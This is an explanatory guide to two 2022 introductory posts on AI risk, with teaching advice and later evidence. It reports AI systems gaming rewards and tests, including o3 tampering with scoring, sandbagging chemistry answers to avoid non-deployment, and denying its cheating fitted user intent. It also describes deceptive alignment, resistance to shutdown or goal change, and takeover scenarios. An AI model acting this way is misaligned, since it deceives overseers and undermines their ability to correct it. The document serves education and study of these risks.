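# The "AI Risk Intro" posts by Callum McDougall and L Rudolf L (2022): what they argue and how to use them with newcomers

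## What the two posts are and whom they were written for

Callum McDougall and L Rudolf L published two introductory essays, *AI Risk Intro 1: Advanced AI Might Be Very Bad* and *AI Risk Intro 2: Solving The Problem*, in September 2022. Both appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site where much writing on AI safety is first published, and on the EA Forum, which serves the effective altruism movement. "AI risk" here means the risk that advanced AI systems cause a catastrophe for all of civilisation. The first post argues that this risk is serious, and the second surveys the research meant to reduce it. Together they take about an hour to read.

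### The authors

McDougall was already building courses in 2022. *Introducing the Existential Risks Introductory Course (ERIC)* (2022), from the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative, credits McDougall with most of the curriculum, an introduction to threats to humanity's future. The organisers kept effective altruism out of the branding in the hope of reaching different people. McDougall's forum history for that summer also includes a practicum in distillation, or rewriting hard research in plainer form. McDougall later founded ARENA, a programme that teaches technical AI safety skills, and then moved into interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models. McDougall's profile lists about six months on the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, followed by a current post at Google DeepMind. A publication list kept by Arthur Conmy, a colleague there, shows McDougall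 as first author of the *Gemma Scope 2* technical paper (2025).

L Rudolf L is the pen name of Rudolf Laine, who has since done AI safety research, some of it at the training programme MATS. Laine has also written a scenario called "A History of the Future" and co-written the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*. Laine co-founded the company Workshop Labs and later joined another, Thinking Machines Lab.

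### The bounty

McDougall and L Rudolf L wrote the first post for a contest, according to its opening line. It was the Center for AI Safety's *$20K in Bounties for AI Safety Public Materials*, which Woodside, Hendrycks and Zhang announced on 4 August 2022. They complained that few technologists, researchers or policymakers thought seriously about catastrophic risk from AI, and that a curious outsider might have to read whole books or long sequences of posts to learn why anyone worried. Good short introductions existed, but some were out of date. The Center therefore offered up to ten awards of $2,000 for new explainers submitted by 31 December 2022.

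The rules defined "publicly understandable" to mean that someone could follow the piece without ever having read a book or technical paper on AI safety, or anything on LessWrong or the EA Forum. An entry could still assume some knowledge of deep learning (the branch of machine learning behind current AI systems) and its mathematics. In the comments, the organisers added that the best pieces would probably suit either machine learning researchers or clever people who knew nothing about machine learning.

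An "explainer" had to digest existing research and draw on several sources. A commenter proposed bullet-point summaries of the recommended readings, and an organiser from the Center for AI Safety replied that they wanted more than rewordings of single earlier works. The organisers set no length but expected most winning entries to take less than 30 minutes. They ruled out anything they believed false or misleading, and would award prize money only to material they would want to use in their own outreach.

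They also published a wish list of topics. The first post covers much of it, including deceptive alignment, power-seeking behaviour and badly chosen proxies for what people want. It leaves out AI weaponisation because the authors treat human misuse as a different kind of risk.

No public list of winners has come to light, so it is unknown whether the post won anything. The contest's original funding came from the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. The organisers later said the bounty was still running, with funding from elsewhere. One of them, Oliver Z, wrote that they had awarded prizes throughout the contest and promised a detailed update in January. A reader afterwards asked whether the results had ever appeared.

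### Length, order and intended readers

The dates and estimated reading times differ slightly between the two sites. The LessWrong figures come from the site's tag page for the contest, *AI Safety Public Materials*, and the EA Forum figures come from McDougall's post list.

| | First post | Second post |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | 11 September 2022, 30 minutes | 22 September 2022, 27 minutes |
| EA Forum | 11 September 2022, 30 minutes | 24 September 2022, 28 minutes |

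The first post takes 30 minutes to read, which is about the longest the organisers had in mind. It is that long partly because it assumes less knowledge than the rules allowed. It claims to require no prior knowledge, so it opens by explaining what computers can and cannot do, and tells readers who already understand machine learning to skip that part. It then argues that AGI is likely, that it will have misaligned goals by default, and that a misaligned AGI could overpower humanity. The post ends with sketches of what a catastrophe might look like.

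The second post opens by explaining why researchers had not yet agreed on how to tackle the problem. It then covers six classes of work, with short portraits of organisations, and closes with an appeal to take the problem up. It is meant for readers who are "relatively unfamiliar" with the field and want a taste of it. The authors refer people who know more, such as graduates of the AGI Safety Fundamentals reading course, to a survey by Thomas Larsen, which they expect to be a much better summary for those readers. They also warn that the space they give to an approach does not indicate how many people work on it. This warning is worth passing on when teaching from the post, since newcomers will otherwise assume that the table of contents shows how researchers are distributed across the field.

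### Programming by steps and programming by training

The rest of the material depends on one technical distinction. In classical programming, a person breaks a goal such as "win at chess" into smaller steps until each is simple enough for a machine to carry out blindly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked this way. The programmers supplied all the insight, and the machine added speed. The authors call such programs "executable logic".

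Machine learning is, in their matching phrase, "executable statistics". The programmer specifies how the system is to learn from data, and the learning produces the behaviour. The first post sets this out as a loop of six steps:

1. Define a model: an equation that turns inputs into an output and contains unknown constants, the parameters. Large models have billions of them.
2. Set the parameters at random.
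3. Let the system attempt the task. At first it produces gibberish.
4. Use an algorithm called gradient descent to find which way to move each parameter so that the system does slightly better, for instance on a set of examples.
5. Move all the parameters a little in that direction.
6. Return to the third step, and stop when improvement has stalled, patience has run out or the computing budget is gone.

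For a post that assumes no knowledge, the fourth step goes by quickly. The authors say what gradient descent achieves and name the method that calculates the gradient, backpropagation, but give no example. The arithmetic is easy to show in miniature. Take a model with one parameter, *w*, which multiplies its input by *w*, and a single training example: the input 2 should give 6. Suppose that the random starting value is *w* = 1. The model then answers 2, which is 4 too low, and the squared error is 16. The gradient is the rate at which this error changes as *w* grows, and here it is −16, so raising *w* will reduce the error. The rule for the small shift is

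new *w* = old *w* − (step size × gradient).

With a step size of 0.1, *w* becomes 2.6 and the answer 5.2. The next pass gives *w* = 2.92 and an answer of 5.84, and further passes bring *w* arbitrarily close to 3. Training a large model follows the same procedure with billions of parameters at once, and backpropagation makes it practical to compute that many gradients.

Nobody wrote "multiply by three" in this program. A model with more parameters could also have fitted the example by adding four to its input. Both rules give zero error, so the loop would not have favored either one. The first post's worry about what AI systems really learn starts from this point.

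### What AI could do in September 2022

The posts came out after OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in 2020, and its image generator DALL-E 2, which the authors used to make their illustrations. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until 30 November 2022, less than twelve weeks after the first post and a month before the contest closed. Most of the outsiders the contest was meant to reach had probably never typed a question to a language model, so the authors had to persuade them that such systems worked at all.

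The authors gave examples of recent progress in AI. Machines could write essays as well as a middling college student, turn a description into a picture hundreds of times faster than an artist, and explain jokes. For decades, formal reasoning had been easy for computers, while everyday perception and language had been out of reach. The authors held that machine learning had broken this pattern, known as Moravec's paradox, in just a few years. Their rule of thumb was that the best systems could do "anything a human can do in a few seconds of thought". These systems could write fluent text as long as it didn't require thinking really hard. The authors added that progress might still stall for years.

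AI progress did not stall, and the rule of thumb of a few seconds of thought is now far too low. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score, within the contestants' time limit of two sessions of four and a half hours. Someone who gives the first post to a newcomer today should replace its list of abilities but can keep its description of the training loop, because companies still train their models by gradient descent.

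### AGI and intent alignment

McDougall and L Rudolf L define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a machine that can behave intelligently in many different domains. They contrast it with narrow AI, which excels at one task but cannot invent new ways of solving problems or apply its skill to other fields. Their example of generality is the human species, which went from making crude tools to building space shuttles, though evolution never trained it to build them.

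This definition doesn't specify how many domains the machine must handle, or how well. In 2022 that did little harm, because no system came close on any reading. By late 2026 a single model can write software, prove theorems and hold a conversation, so a reader who takes the definition literally could fairly conclude that AGI has arrived. To estimate when AGI will come, the authors use a survey in which researchers were asked about something much more demanding: machines that accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A discussion group will avoid some confusion by agreeing on which of the two it means.

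McDougall and Rudolf take their definition of "aligned" from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who calls a system intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its human operators want it to do. An incompetent system can therefore still be aligned, such as an AI assistant that books a flight for the wrong day because it misread an email. An assistant that steers its user towards a more expensive airline because its training rewarded commissions, and hides the cheaper fare, is misaligned however skilfully it does so. McDougall and Rudolf regard failures of competence as the smaller problem. They use "alignment problem" to mean the difficulty of building aligned systems, and they stress that in 2022 nobody knew how to reliably give a sophisticated system any chosen goal, let alone a good one.

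Intent alignment is a modest standard in one respect, because it doesn't require the operators to have good intentions. A system that faithfully helps its owner commit a crime is still intent-aligned.

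## Explaining the case for risk with the first post

The first post argues in steps, and a newcomer may accept some and reject others. Going through them one at a time shows where they disagree. A few of the steps also need fixing before anyone teaches them.

### Training selects for performance

McDougall and Rudolf compare the start of training to throwing a dart into a space with a billion dimensions, one for each parameter. When training stops, people know only that the model does well on its training examples. It may have learned what its designers wanted, or something similar that fits those examples equally well. It may even give the right answers only while doing so serves some other goal.

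The post's best illustration comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), who trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for touching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

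Call the real reward *R*, and let *R′* be an imaginary reward that pays 10 for reaching the right-hand end. On the training levels an agent that earns one earns the other, so

*R* = *R′* on every training level,

and gradient descent would push the parameters the same way whichever of the two the designers had in mind. A million more levels of the same kind would leave "get the coin" and "go right" exactly tied. Only moving the coin separates them. When Langosco and colleagues moved it, the agent generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. It still jumped and dodged competently, so its skills had carried over to the new levels and the intended goal had not.

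This failure is hard to see from the raw score. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in *CoinRun* on 100,000 levels and tested it on 50,000 others with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin 59.13% of the time, only slightly more often than a crude policy that just kept moving right, with or without a jump. That policy got it 55.50% of the time, because the coin is often in the way. In one test level, the trained agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall forever, with the coin behind it.

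A teacher should also mention that small changes to training greatly reduced the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels helped a great deal. In the replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level was enough. But these fixes required someone to suspect which two goals the agent might be confusing. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Few people could have predicted whether the agent would follow colour or shape, so a teacher can ask the class to guess before revealing the result.

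Training evidently does not pick at random from all the models that fit the data, but the dart image can lead people to reason as if it did. They draw the stronger conclusion that training will probably produce a bad model, because a billion-dimensional space must hold far more bad models than good ones. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticise this kind of reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They are responding to an argument set out by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith about "schemers", AI systems that hide ulterior motives. Their parody of it imagines a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008 ways to get every example right and give any answers to the rest. Nearly all of them are useless at addition, so by the same reasoning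 the network should fail on new sums, but in practice it learns to add.

Defenders of counting arguments reply that nobody should count all the possibilities equally. Simple rules correspond to many more parameter settings than complicated ones, so a properly weighted count predicts that networks will learn to add. But the count doesn't imply that they will learn the goal their designers intended, since "go right" may be simpler than "find the coin". Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, adds in reply to the essay that a system clever enough to scheme could do well in training whatever its goal, because giving the right answers would serve any goal. He says this kind of scheming is far beyond the CoinRun agents.

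The dispute was still going in May 2026, when *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compared it to a geometry puzzle about an equilateral triangle drawn inside a circle. The puzzle asks for the chance that a random chord of the circle is longer than a side of the triangle. The answer is a third, a half or a quarter, depending on what "random" means. In the comments, the essay's author says that counting gives some evidence, but that the evidence weakens as the count departs from how developers train these systems, which seems right. The post claims only that we don't know where the dart has landed, and a teacher should claim no more than that.

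### Intelligence and goals

Newcomers often object that an AI smart enough to cause a catastrophe would be smart enough to know that nobody wanted one. The post answers with the orthogonality thesis, which it takes from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. An AI could know what people want without wanting it too. Humans, for example, know that evolution gave them their appetites because these helped their ancestors reproduce, but they don't make having as many descendants as possible their only goal. The post concedes in a footnote that a very stupid agent couldn't hold a very complicated goal.

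Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that almost any goal would lead an agent to pursue some of the same subgoals. An agent has a reason to stay on and to resist changes to its goal, because it won't achieve that goal if somebody switches it off or gives it a different one. More resources, better technology and sharper thinking also help with nearly any goal. Bostrom's stock example, an AI that cares only about paperclips, would want factories and engineering skill.

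From these two theses the post concludes that an AGI is "likely to develop goals which will be bad for humans by default". The conclusion doesn't follow. Orthogonality is a claim about what could exist, and it is silent on which goals training will produce. Instrumental convergence applies just as well to an AGI that wants exactly what its operators want, since that system would also do better with more resources. To get from the two theses to "likely", a teacher has to add several premises:

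1. The AGI pursues goals across many situations instead of just answering what people ask.
2. Its final goals differ from what people want, by enough to matter.
3. Those goals are ambitious. An assistant that wants only to book a cheap flight by Friday has little use for world domination.
4. It understands its situation well enough to see that power would help.
5. Taking power looks better to it than working within the rules, given the risk of failure.

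Other introductions state some of these openly. In *Why Would AI "Aim" to Defeat Humanity?*, on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky says the danger comes from aims that are both unintended and ambitious. In *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, Carlsmith limits the concern to agents that are suitably capable and aware of what is going on.

Premise 2 deserves the most time. Eleven days before the first post appeared, Katja Grace published *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), a list of holes in arguments of this type. She later discussed it with Matthew van der Merwe and Pablo Stafforini for their newsletter, *Future Matters*. The question that mattered most to her was how close developers get to human values when they aim for them and miss. She found it plausible that they get fairly close, compared with how much people's values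 already differ. She had heard no decisive argument either way, and the theses can't provide one, because the question is about what training does.

### Why an AI would have goals at all

The post uses an economic argument from a 2016 essay by the writer Gwern Branwen to explain why future AI might not be like Google Maps, which is useful but doesn't seem to have goals. The argument is that agents, systems that take actions in pursuit of goals, will be better than tools at getting things done. They will also learn better, because they can gather their own data and improve their own training. Developers who refuse to build agents will then lose to those who do.

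This argument has aged better than anything else in the post. AI companies now sell agents that write and run software with little supervision. The research organisation METR tracks how long a human expert would need for the software tasks an AI can complete. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the record was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026, for tasks that the AI completes 80% of the time. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year.

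The post's other argument is weaker. It appeals to theorems which supposedly show that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility (the average value of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) will make stupid mistakes and let others exploit it. The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputed this in "There are no coherence theorems" (2023). The theorems assume, among other things, that an agent can rank any two options or is exactly indifferent between them. Real preferences have gaps, though. For example, someone may be unable to rank a job in Paris against a job in Tokyo, even if the Paris job comes with an extra €100. Such a person could swap Paris-plus-€100 for Tokyo, then Tokyo for plain Paris, and end up €100 poorer for nothing. They can avoid this loss by never taking an option that is worse than one they have already turned down. Nobody can exploit the gaps in the preferences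 of an agent that follows this rule, even though the agent still doesn't maximise expected utility.

One can reply that such an agent gradually fills in its gaps as it makes choices and so comes to resemble a maximiser. Either way, a teacher can leave out the theorems with little loss to a beginner, since the economic argument supports this step without them.

McDougall and Rudolf had their own doubts. They mention Eric Drexler's picture of a future in which many AI systems each provide a service, with no single agent in charge. They also mention a theory, a week old when they wrote, that language models are "simulators" that continue a text much as a physics program continues a trajectory, and can imitate an agent without being one. The AI agents of 2026 fit both accounts to some extent, as well as the account of AI as an agent. Developers first train a model to predict text, then reward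 it for completing tasks, and customers use the result as a service. The resulting system clearly pursues the task it is given. Premise 3 depends on whether it also has any goal that outlasts the task, which is much harder to tell.

### Outer and inner misalignment

The post calls it outer misalignment when the reward is wrong, and inner misalignment when a system learns the wrong thing from a correct reward.

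The first post introduces outer misalignment through Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Its example is Soviet factories that made masses of tiny nails when planners counted nails, and a few huge ones when planners weighed them. (The story draws heavily on a satirical cartoon, so it is safer to tell it as a parable.) AI systems have done similar things. One learned to crash its game, presumably because it couldn't lose a crashed game. Another, which had to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back, hid details of the photograph in the map too faintly for people to notice. The post predicts that such specification gaming will get worse as systems find more powerful solutions and designers set tasks that are harder to specify.

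The post explains inner misalignment by analogy with evolution, which "trained" humans to reproduce and gave them a liking for sugar and sex. Now that sweets and contraceptives are available, people still pursue both, even when this doesn't lead to reproduction. An AI might likewise learn to "do what my managers would rate highly" instead of what the managers need.

People find the evolution analogy memorable, but critics think it lacks substance. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a response to the AI safety writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says that they offer an extended metaphor instead of a theory that data could refute. Belrose and Pope object to the idea that a creature has one exact inner goal. They borrow an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, in which a frog snaps at small black dots that, in its pond, are nearly always flies. They think there is no deeper answer to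 whether the frog is after flies or dots, and that evolution only had to produce a frog that behaves well in the surroundings it is likely to encounter. But surroundings change. Evolution selected humans for having children, yet South Korea's fertility rate was down to 0.78 children per woman in 2022. CoinRun shows the same problem in an experiment that anyone can repeat, so it should come first, with evolution as an illustration.

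You can tell the two failures apart by asking whether the unwanted behaviour deserved its reward under the rules as written. The coin was a good reward, so CoinRun is a case of inner misalignment. The post admits that the division isn't clean, and recent evidence supports this. In June 2025 METR published "Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking", a study of how often AI agents cheat on its tests. OpenAI's model o3 tampered with the scoring or exploited a loophole in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts (under 1%) at a larger and more general set. METR thought the gap might exist because the research tasks let the model see the whole scoring program. In one case, the task was to make a program faster, and the model altered how the test measured time. o3 answered no all ten times it was asked whether its cheating fitted the user's intentions.

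METR was testing o3, not training it, so the model must already have had the habit. Presumably training had sometimes rewarded tricks of this kind, which would be outer misalignment. The model then used them on new tasks, which looks more like inner misalignment. The ten answers are also a better reply to "surely it would know" than the paperclip example is.

### Deceptive alignment

Suppose a system picks up its own goal early in training and later works out that it is being trained. It may reason that if it scores badly, its developers will change it, and it will stop pursuing its present goal. So it behaves well until it no longer needs to. The post calls this scenario "highly speculative", but adds that it may be the most worrying failure, since good behaviour would then be no reassurance.

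There was little evidence to show a sceptic in 2022, but there is more now. In September 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI published "Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training". They built 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments and counted covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information that mattered to the task. Before the anti-scheming training, OpenAI's o3 took covert actions in 13% of cases. In one environment, it came across a document indicating that a model would not be deployed if it did too well at chemistry, and it deliberately got answers wrong.

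Further training cut the rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often remarked in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the researchers showed that this awareness made covert actions rarer, so some of the improvement may have come from the models behaving better because they thought they were being tested. The researchers also designed the environments to tempt the models, so the 13% is weak evidence of how often they would act covertly in ordinary use.

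So frontier models do sometimes deceive, and they can do it to avoid consequences for themselves. The post's scenario also requires a system to acquire a lasting goal in training and conceal it for as long as it has to. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. That looks too confident after results like these, though they don't establish the full scenario, which is still speculative.

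### From a bad goal to a lost future

Why couldn't people just switch a misaligned AGI off? The post asks readers to imagine a second Earth with a tenth of our population and an average IQ of 60. We can reach it only through its internet, and we want to take it over. We would start by earning money there legally, since its companies would gain by hiring us. If its governments restricted our work, employers would have a reason to dodge the rules. Later we could bribe people and plant back doors in computer systems, all while seeming cooperative. Some inhabitants might catch on, but cutting us off would mean ripping out much of their own infrastructure, and our own record on climate change and COVID-19 suggests that they would struggle to act together. (At one point the post has "the citizens of Earth 1" hiring us. It means Earth 2.)

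The story shows convincingly that an attacker doesn't need a body. It is less convincing about who would win, because it gives our side ten times as many people, a 40-point IQ advantage and complete unity, and gives the other side no help. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, whose argument van der Merwe and Stafforini summarise, think this misdescribes the conflict. They argue that humans could use AI systems with short-term goals against any AI with long-term plans, and they expect AI's advantage over humans to be smaller in long-term planning than in short-term work. An obvious worry is that the AIs helping humans would come from the same kind of training as the AIs they were opposing. The post also suggests that AIs could coordinate better than people, for instance by altering their own code to make a promise binding.

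Someone who doubts that AI will ever be vastly cleverer than people may find an argument about how many AIs there could be more persuasive. The post points out that training a model costs far more than running it, so whoever can afford to train one can run thousands of copies. Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* makes this argument as an alternative to Bostrom's picture of an AI with "cognitive superpowers".

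The post also describes a route to disaster without a coup, which Paul Christiano calls "going out with a whimper" and considers significantly more likely than a coup. Institutions pursue what they can measure, such as profit instead of value to society, or reported crime instead of actual crime. Machine learning is a general way of raising a measured number. If one carmaker does 15% better after handing its finance chief's decisions to an AI, its rival will be tempted to replace its chief executive with one. Each step brings visible gains, but over time the numbers stop reflecting what they were meant to measure.

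People have long lived with bad measures, and they replace them when the harm becomes plain. The first post argues that this kind of reform has always depended on persuading the people who carry out decisions, since they can refuse. Once computer systems carry out the decisions, there may be nobody left to persuade. This version of the argument needs only outer misalignment and competition, so a listener who rejected deceptive alignment still has to answer it.

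### Facts to correct before repeating them

Several of the post's supporting facts are wrong or out of date, though the argument depends on none of them.

| What the post says | What to say instead |
|---|---|
| AI researchers gave "an average" of 5% to an extremely bad outcome | The median answer was 5% |
| DeepMind released EfficientZero | Researchers at Tsinghua University, Berkeley and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute built it, starting from DeepMind's MuZero |
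| AlphaGo beat the top-rated Go player in 2016 | It beat Lee Sedol in 2016, and the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in 2017 |
| AlphaZero beat AlphaGo 100–0 | AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program, did |
| The CoinRun paper is called *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* | Its title is now *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* |

A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers asked some of them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median of 1,321 answers was 5%, while the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. The paper's own survey of the audience at a Harvard event on the subject found a mean of 50.5%, which mostly reflects who chose to attend.

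Estimates of when AGI will arrive depend heavily on how the question is worded. The post cites a 2022 survey in which researchers gave a 50% chance of machines outdoing people at every task within 37 years. A year later, the researchers' estimate had moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. But when asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, which sounds like much the same thing, they answered 2116.

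It would also be misleading to present these figures as the verdict of people who have studied the argument, because *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. Newer forecasts also often cover milder outcomes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from mid-2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause a "major" harm by 2050, defined as at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

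## Explaining the research field with the second post

The second post calls AI alignment "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers had not yet settled what the central problem is, let alone how to work on it. It quotes Paul Christiano on one reason this is dangerous. Engineers usually learn by watching things fail and fixing them, but companies can probably build valuable AI without solving alignment, so failures may not force anyone to solve alignment until it is too late.

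### Sorting research by its purpose

McDougall and Rudolf divide the field by why researchers think their work will help, rather than by its history or along a line from pure mathematics to experiments on large models. They took the scheme from Neel Nanda's *My Overview of the AI Alignment Landscape* (2021). Nanda, an interpretability researcher, wrote it after a confusing year of trying to enter the field. His overview has five types of approach, and the second post adds governance as a sixth.

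The scheme is most useful for showing newcomers what has to be true for a piece of work to matter. People who work on a particular threat are betting that the threat is real, while people who do "robustly good" work are betting that their work will help with whatever threat turns up. The categories overlap, though. Interpretability could serve either bet, and the post files quantilizers under threats even though they are a design for a safer agent. Sorting by motive also leaves no natural place for work that reduces the risk but was done for other reasons. A later survey, *shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, instead groups agendas under headings such as "understand existing models" and gives each agenda a "theory of change".

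| Class and its reasoning | The post's examples | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat models: pick a specific way things could go wrong and work on that | Quantilizers; inner misalignment | Quantilizers remain mostly theory; researchers now study inner misalignment by experiment |
| Plans for safe AGI: have a blueprint ready before somebody builds one | Iterated amplification; debate; assistance games (CHAI, at Berkeley); learning from human feedback | Human feedback is standard practice; debate and CHAI are active; amplification survives mainly as an influence |
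| Robustly good approaches: do what helps in many possible futures | Interpretability (Anthropic); adversarial robustness (Redwood Research); eliciting latent knowledge (Alignment Research Center); forecasting (Ajeya Cotra) | Interpretability has grown; Redwood and the Alignment Research Center have changed projects; forecasters rely more on measured abilities |
| Deconfusion: first work out what "agent" or "goal" means | MIRI; John Wentworth's natural abstractions | MIRI has turned to policy and public argument; Wentworth continues |
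| Governance: find and promote good policies | GovAI | Active, and now with laws to study |
| Field-building: increase the number of capable researchers | AGI Safety Fundamentals; AI Safety Camp; Conjecture; FAR; the bootcamps MLAB and MLSS | BlueDot Impact took over the course; FAR became the research institute FAR.AI; MLAB ended, and McDougall's ARENA does a similar job |

### Quantilizers

The post calls the superintelligent maximiser the oldest threat model in the field. This agent is far cleverer than people and pursues the highest possible score on a slightly wrong goal. Jessica Taylor's 2015 quantilizer pursues the goal less hard. The post skips the details as "quite maths-heavy", but they fit in a few lines.

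Start with a distribution γ over actions, for instance the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely a human is to take them. Rank the actions by expected utility. Keep the top fraction *q* of the probability, discard the rest, and pick at random from what remains. Each remaining action *a* now has probability γ(*a*)/*q*, because dividing by *q* makes the probabilities add up to one again. Let *c*(*a*) be any harm that the utility function overlooks, with *c*(*a*) never below zero. Then

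expected harm = Σ (γ(*a*)/*q*) × *c*(*a*), summed over the remaining actions,

which is at most 1/*q* times the same sum with γ(*a*) over all the actions. That larger sum is the expected harm from simply imitating the human. So a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 is at most 10 times as harmful as the imitator, and one with *q* = 0.01 at most 100 times.

If a human-like choice has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 has a chance of at most 0.000001/0.01, or one in 10,000. It reaches that limit only if every catastrophic action ranks in the top 1%. A maximiser would be certain to choose a catastrophic action if one ranked first. The post therefore overstates the case when it says that a quantilizer "wouldn't take catastrophic actions", because it would still take them, though rarely. The guarantee also covers only one decision at a time. Over 10,000 independent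 decisions at the limit, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%, against 1% for the imitator. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's result, lists repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

A natural question is why the agent should choose at random when it could maximise utility minus a penalty for strange behaviour. *when to use quantilization* explains that such an agent still tends to settle on a single action, and if that action has a hidden cost, nothing limits the damage. The essay also shows that the quantilizer's advantage depends on what kinds of surprise are possible:

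- If the utility function can overlook only harms, quantilizing gives the best available guarantee.
- If the overlooked harms are limited but the overlooked benefits are not, the agent may as well maximise.
- If both are unlimited, only pure imitation gives any guarantee. Human behaviour may be acceptable on average because large hidden benefits offset large hidden harms, and a quantilizer could keep the harms and discard the benefits.

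The post's own criticism is that nobody has specified the set of reasonable human actions. MIRI's *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the same objection and adds two more. Lowering *q* seems to improve performance but raises the risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning. A quantilizer also has no special reason to build successors that quantilize. MIRI had earlier suggested that a quantilizer would avoid handing its job to a maximiser if doing so counted as bizarre under γ. But programmers build optimisers for a living, so it might not count as bizarre under a γ based on their behaviour.

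Quantilizing has a little experimental support. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) used a grid on which good squares were worth 0.9, while a faulty square displayed a reward of 1 but was really worth nothing. A standard learning agent got stuck on the faulty square, and quantilizing helped overcome the problem.

"Best-of-*N*" sampling, a close relative of the quantilizer, is in common use. A language model writes *N* answers and a scoring model picks the one with the highest score. No answer can become more than *N* times as likely as it was before, so choosing the best of 100 carries the same guarantee as *q* = 0.01. It also has the same weakness. According to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), harder selection can improve the true quality of answers up to a threshold and then make them worse. The paper proposes hedging between the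 score and the model's ordinary behaviour. In November 2026, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* tested softer selection among 75 candidate actions for models that control robots. Without any selection, the robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely. Some settings raised this by 8 or 9 percentage points, but very soft selection lost most of the gain. Users therefore still have to find the right setting, as they do with *q*.

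### Iterated amplification

Nanda's long draft, *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape*, explains that a system trained to copy a person should be easier to align than one that finds its own way to a goal, since it is less likely to behave unexpectedly. But the copy can't become more capable than the person. Iterated distillation and amplification is a proposal to get past this limit by repeatedly copying the original while making the original steadily more capable.

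The post tells this as a story. Hannah knows how to do a personal assistant's job, and a model called Martin knows almost nothing. Hannah splits "write a routine email" into small tasks, such as finding the address and choosing a greeting, and does them herself. Martin learns from her answers, first the small tasks and eventually the whole email. Hannah can then use "write an email" as one step in something larger. (By the end she is delegating the invasion of France.)

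Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the procedure more precisely. Amp(*M*) is a human answering questions with the help of a model *M*. Researchers train *M* to imitate Amp(*M*). The human then gets better help from *M*, which improves Amp(*M*), so researchers can train *M* to imitate it again.

It helps to count how many Hannahs the system is worth. The post says Hannah might have three Martins but then describes a structure with two, so this count uses two. At first there is one Hannah. Once Martin is as good as she is, Hannah with two Martins is worth three Hannahs. Martin then learns to match all three, so Hannah with two of the new Martins is worth 1 + 2 × 3 = 7. After *n* rounds the number is 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1, or 2,047 after ten rounds, though only one human ever takes part. The imaginary end point is an infinite tree known as HCH, for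 "Humans Consulting HCH".

All this assumes perfect training. In practice, as Nanda puts it, each amplification takes two steps forward and each distillation takes one back, so the method works only while the gains exceed the losses. Errors can also multiply. Suppose each Hannah in the tree gives a faulty answer 1% of the time, and one faulty answer ruins the result. A tree of 7 Hannahs succeeds 93% of the time, but a tree of 127, after six rounds, succeeds only 28% of the time. Hannah could catch some errors by asking the same question in several ways, but that helps less when her helpers are copies of one model and make the same mistakes.

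Worse, Martin might learn a goal that merely fits Hannah's examples, as the CoinRun agent learned one that merely fit its training levels. Every copy of Martin would then share that goal, and Hannah would be relying on those copies for most of what she knew. In Hubinger's version, the amplified human inspects the model during training whenever the behaviour the model should imitate changes. This adds protection only if the human can tell what the model is doing.

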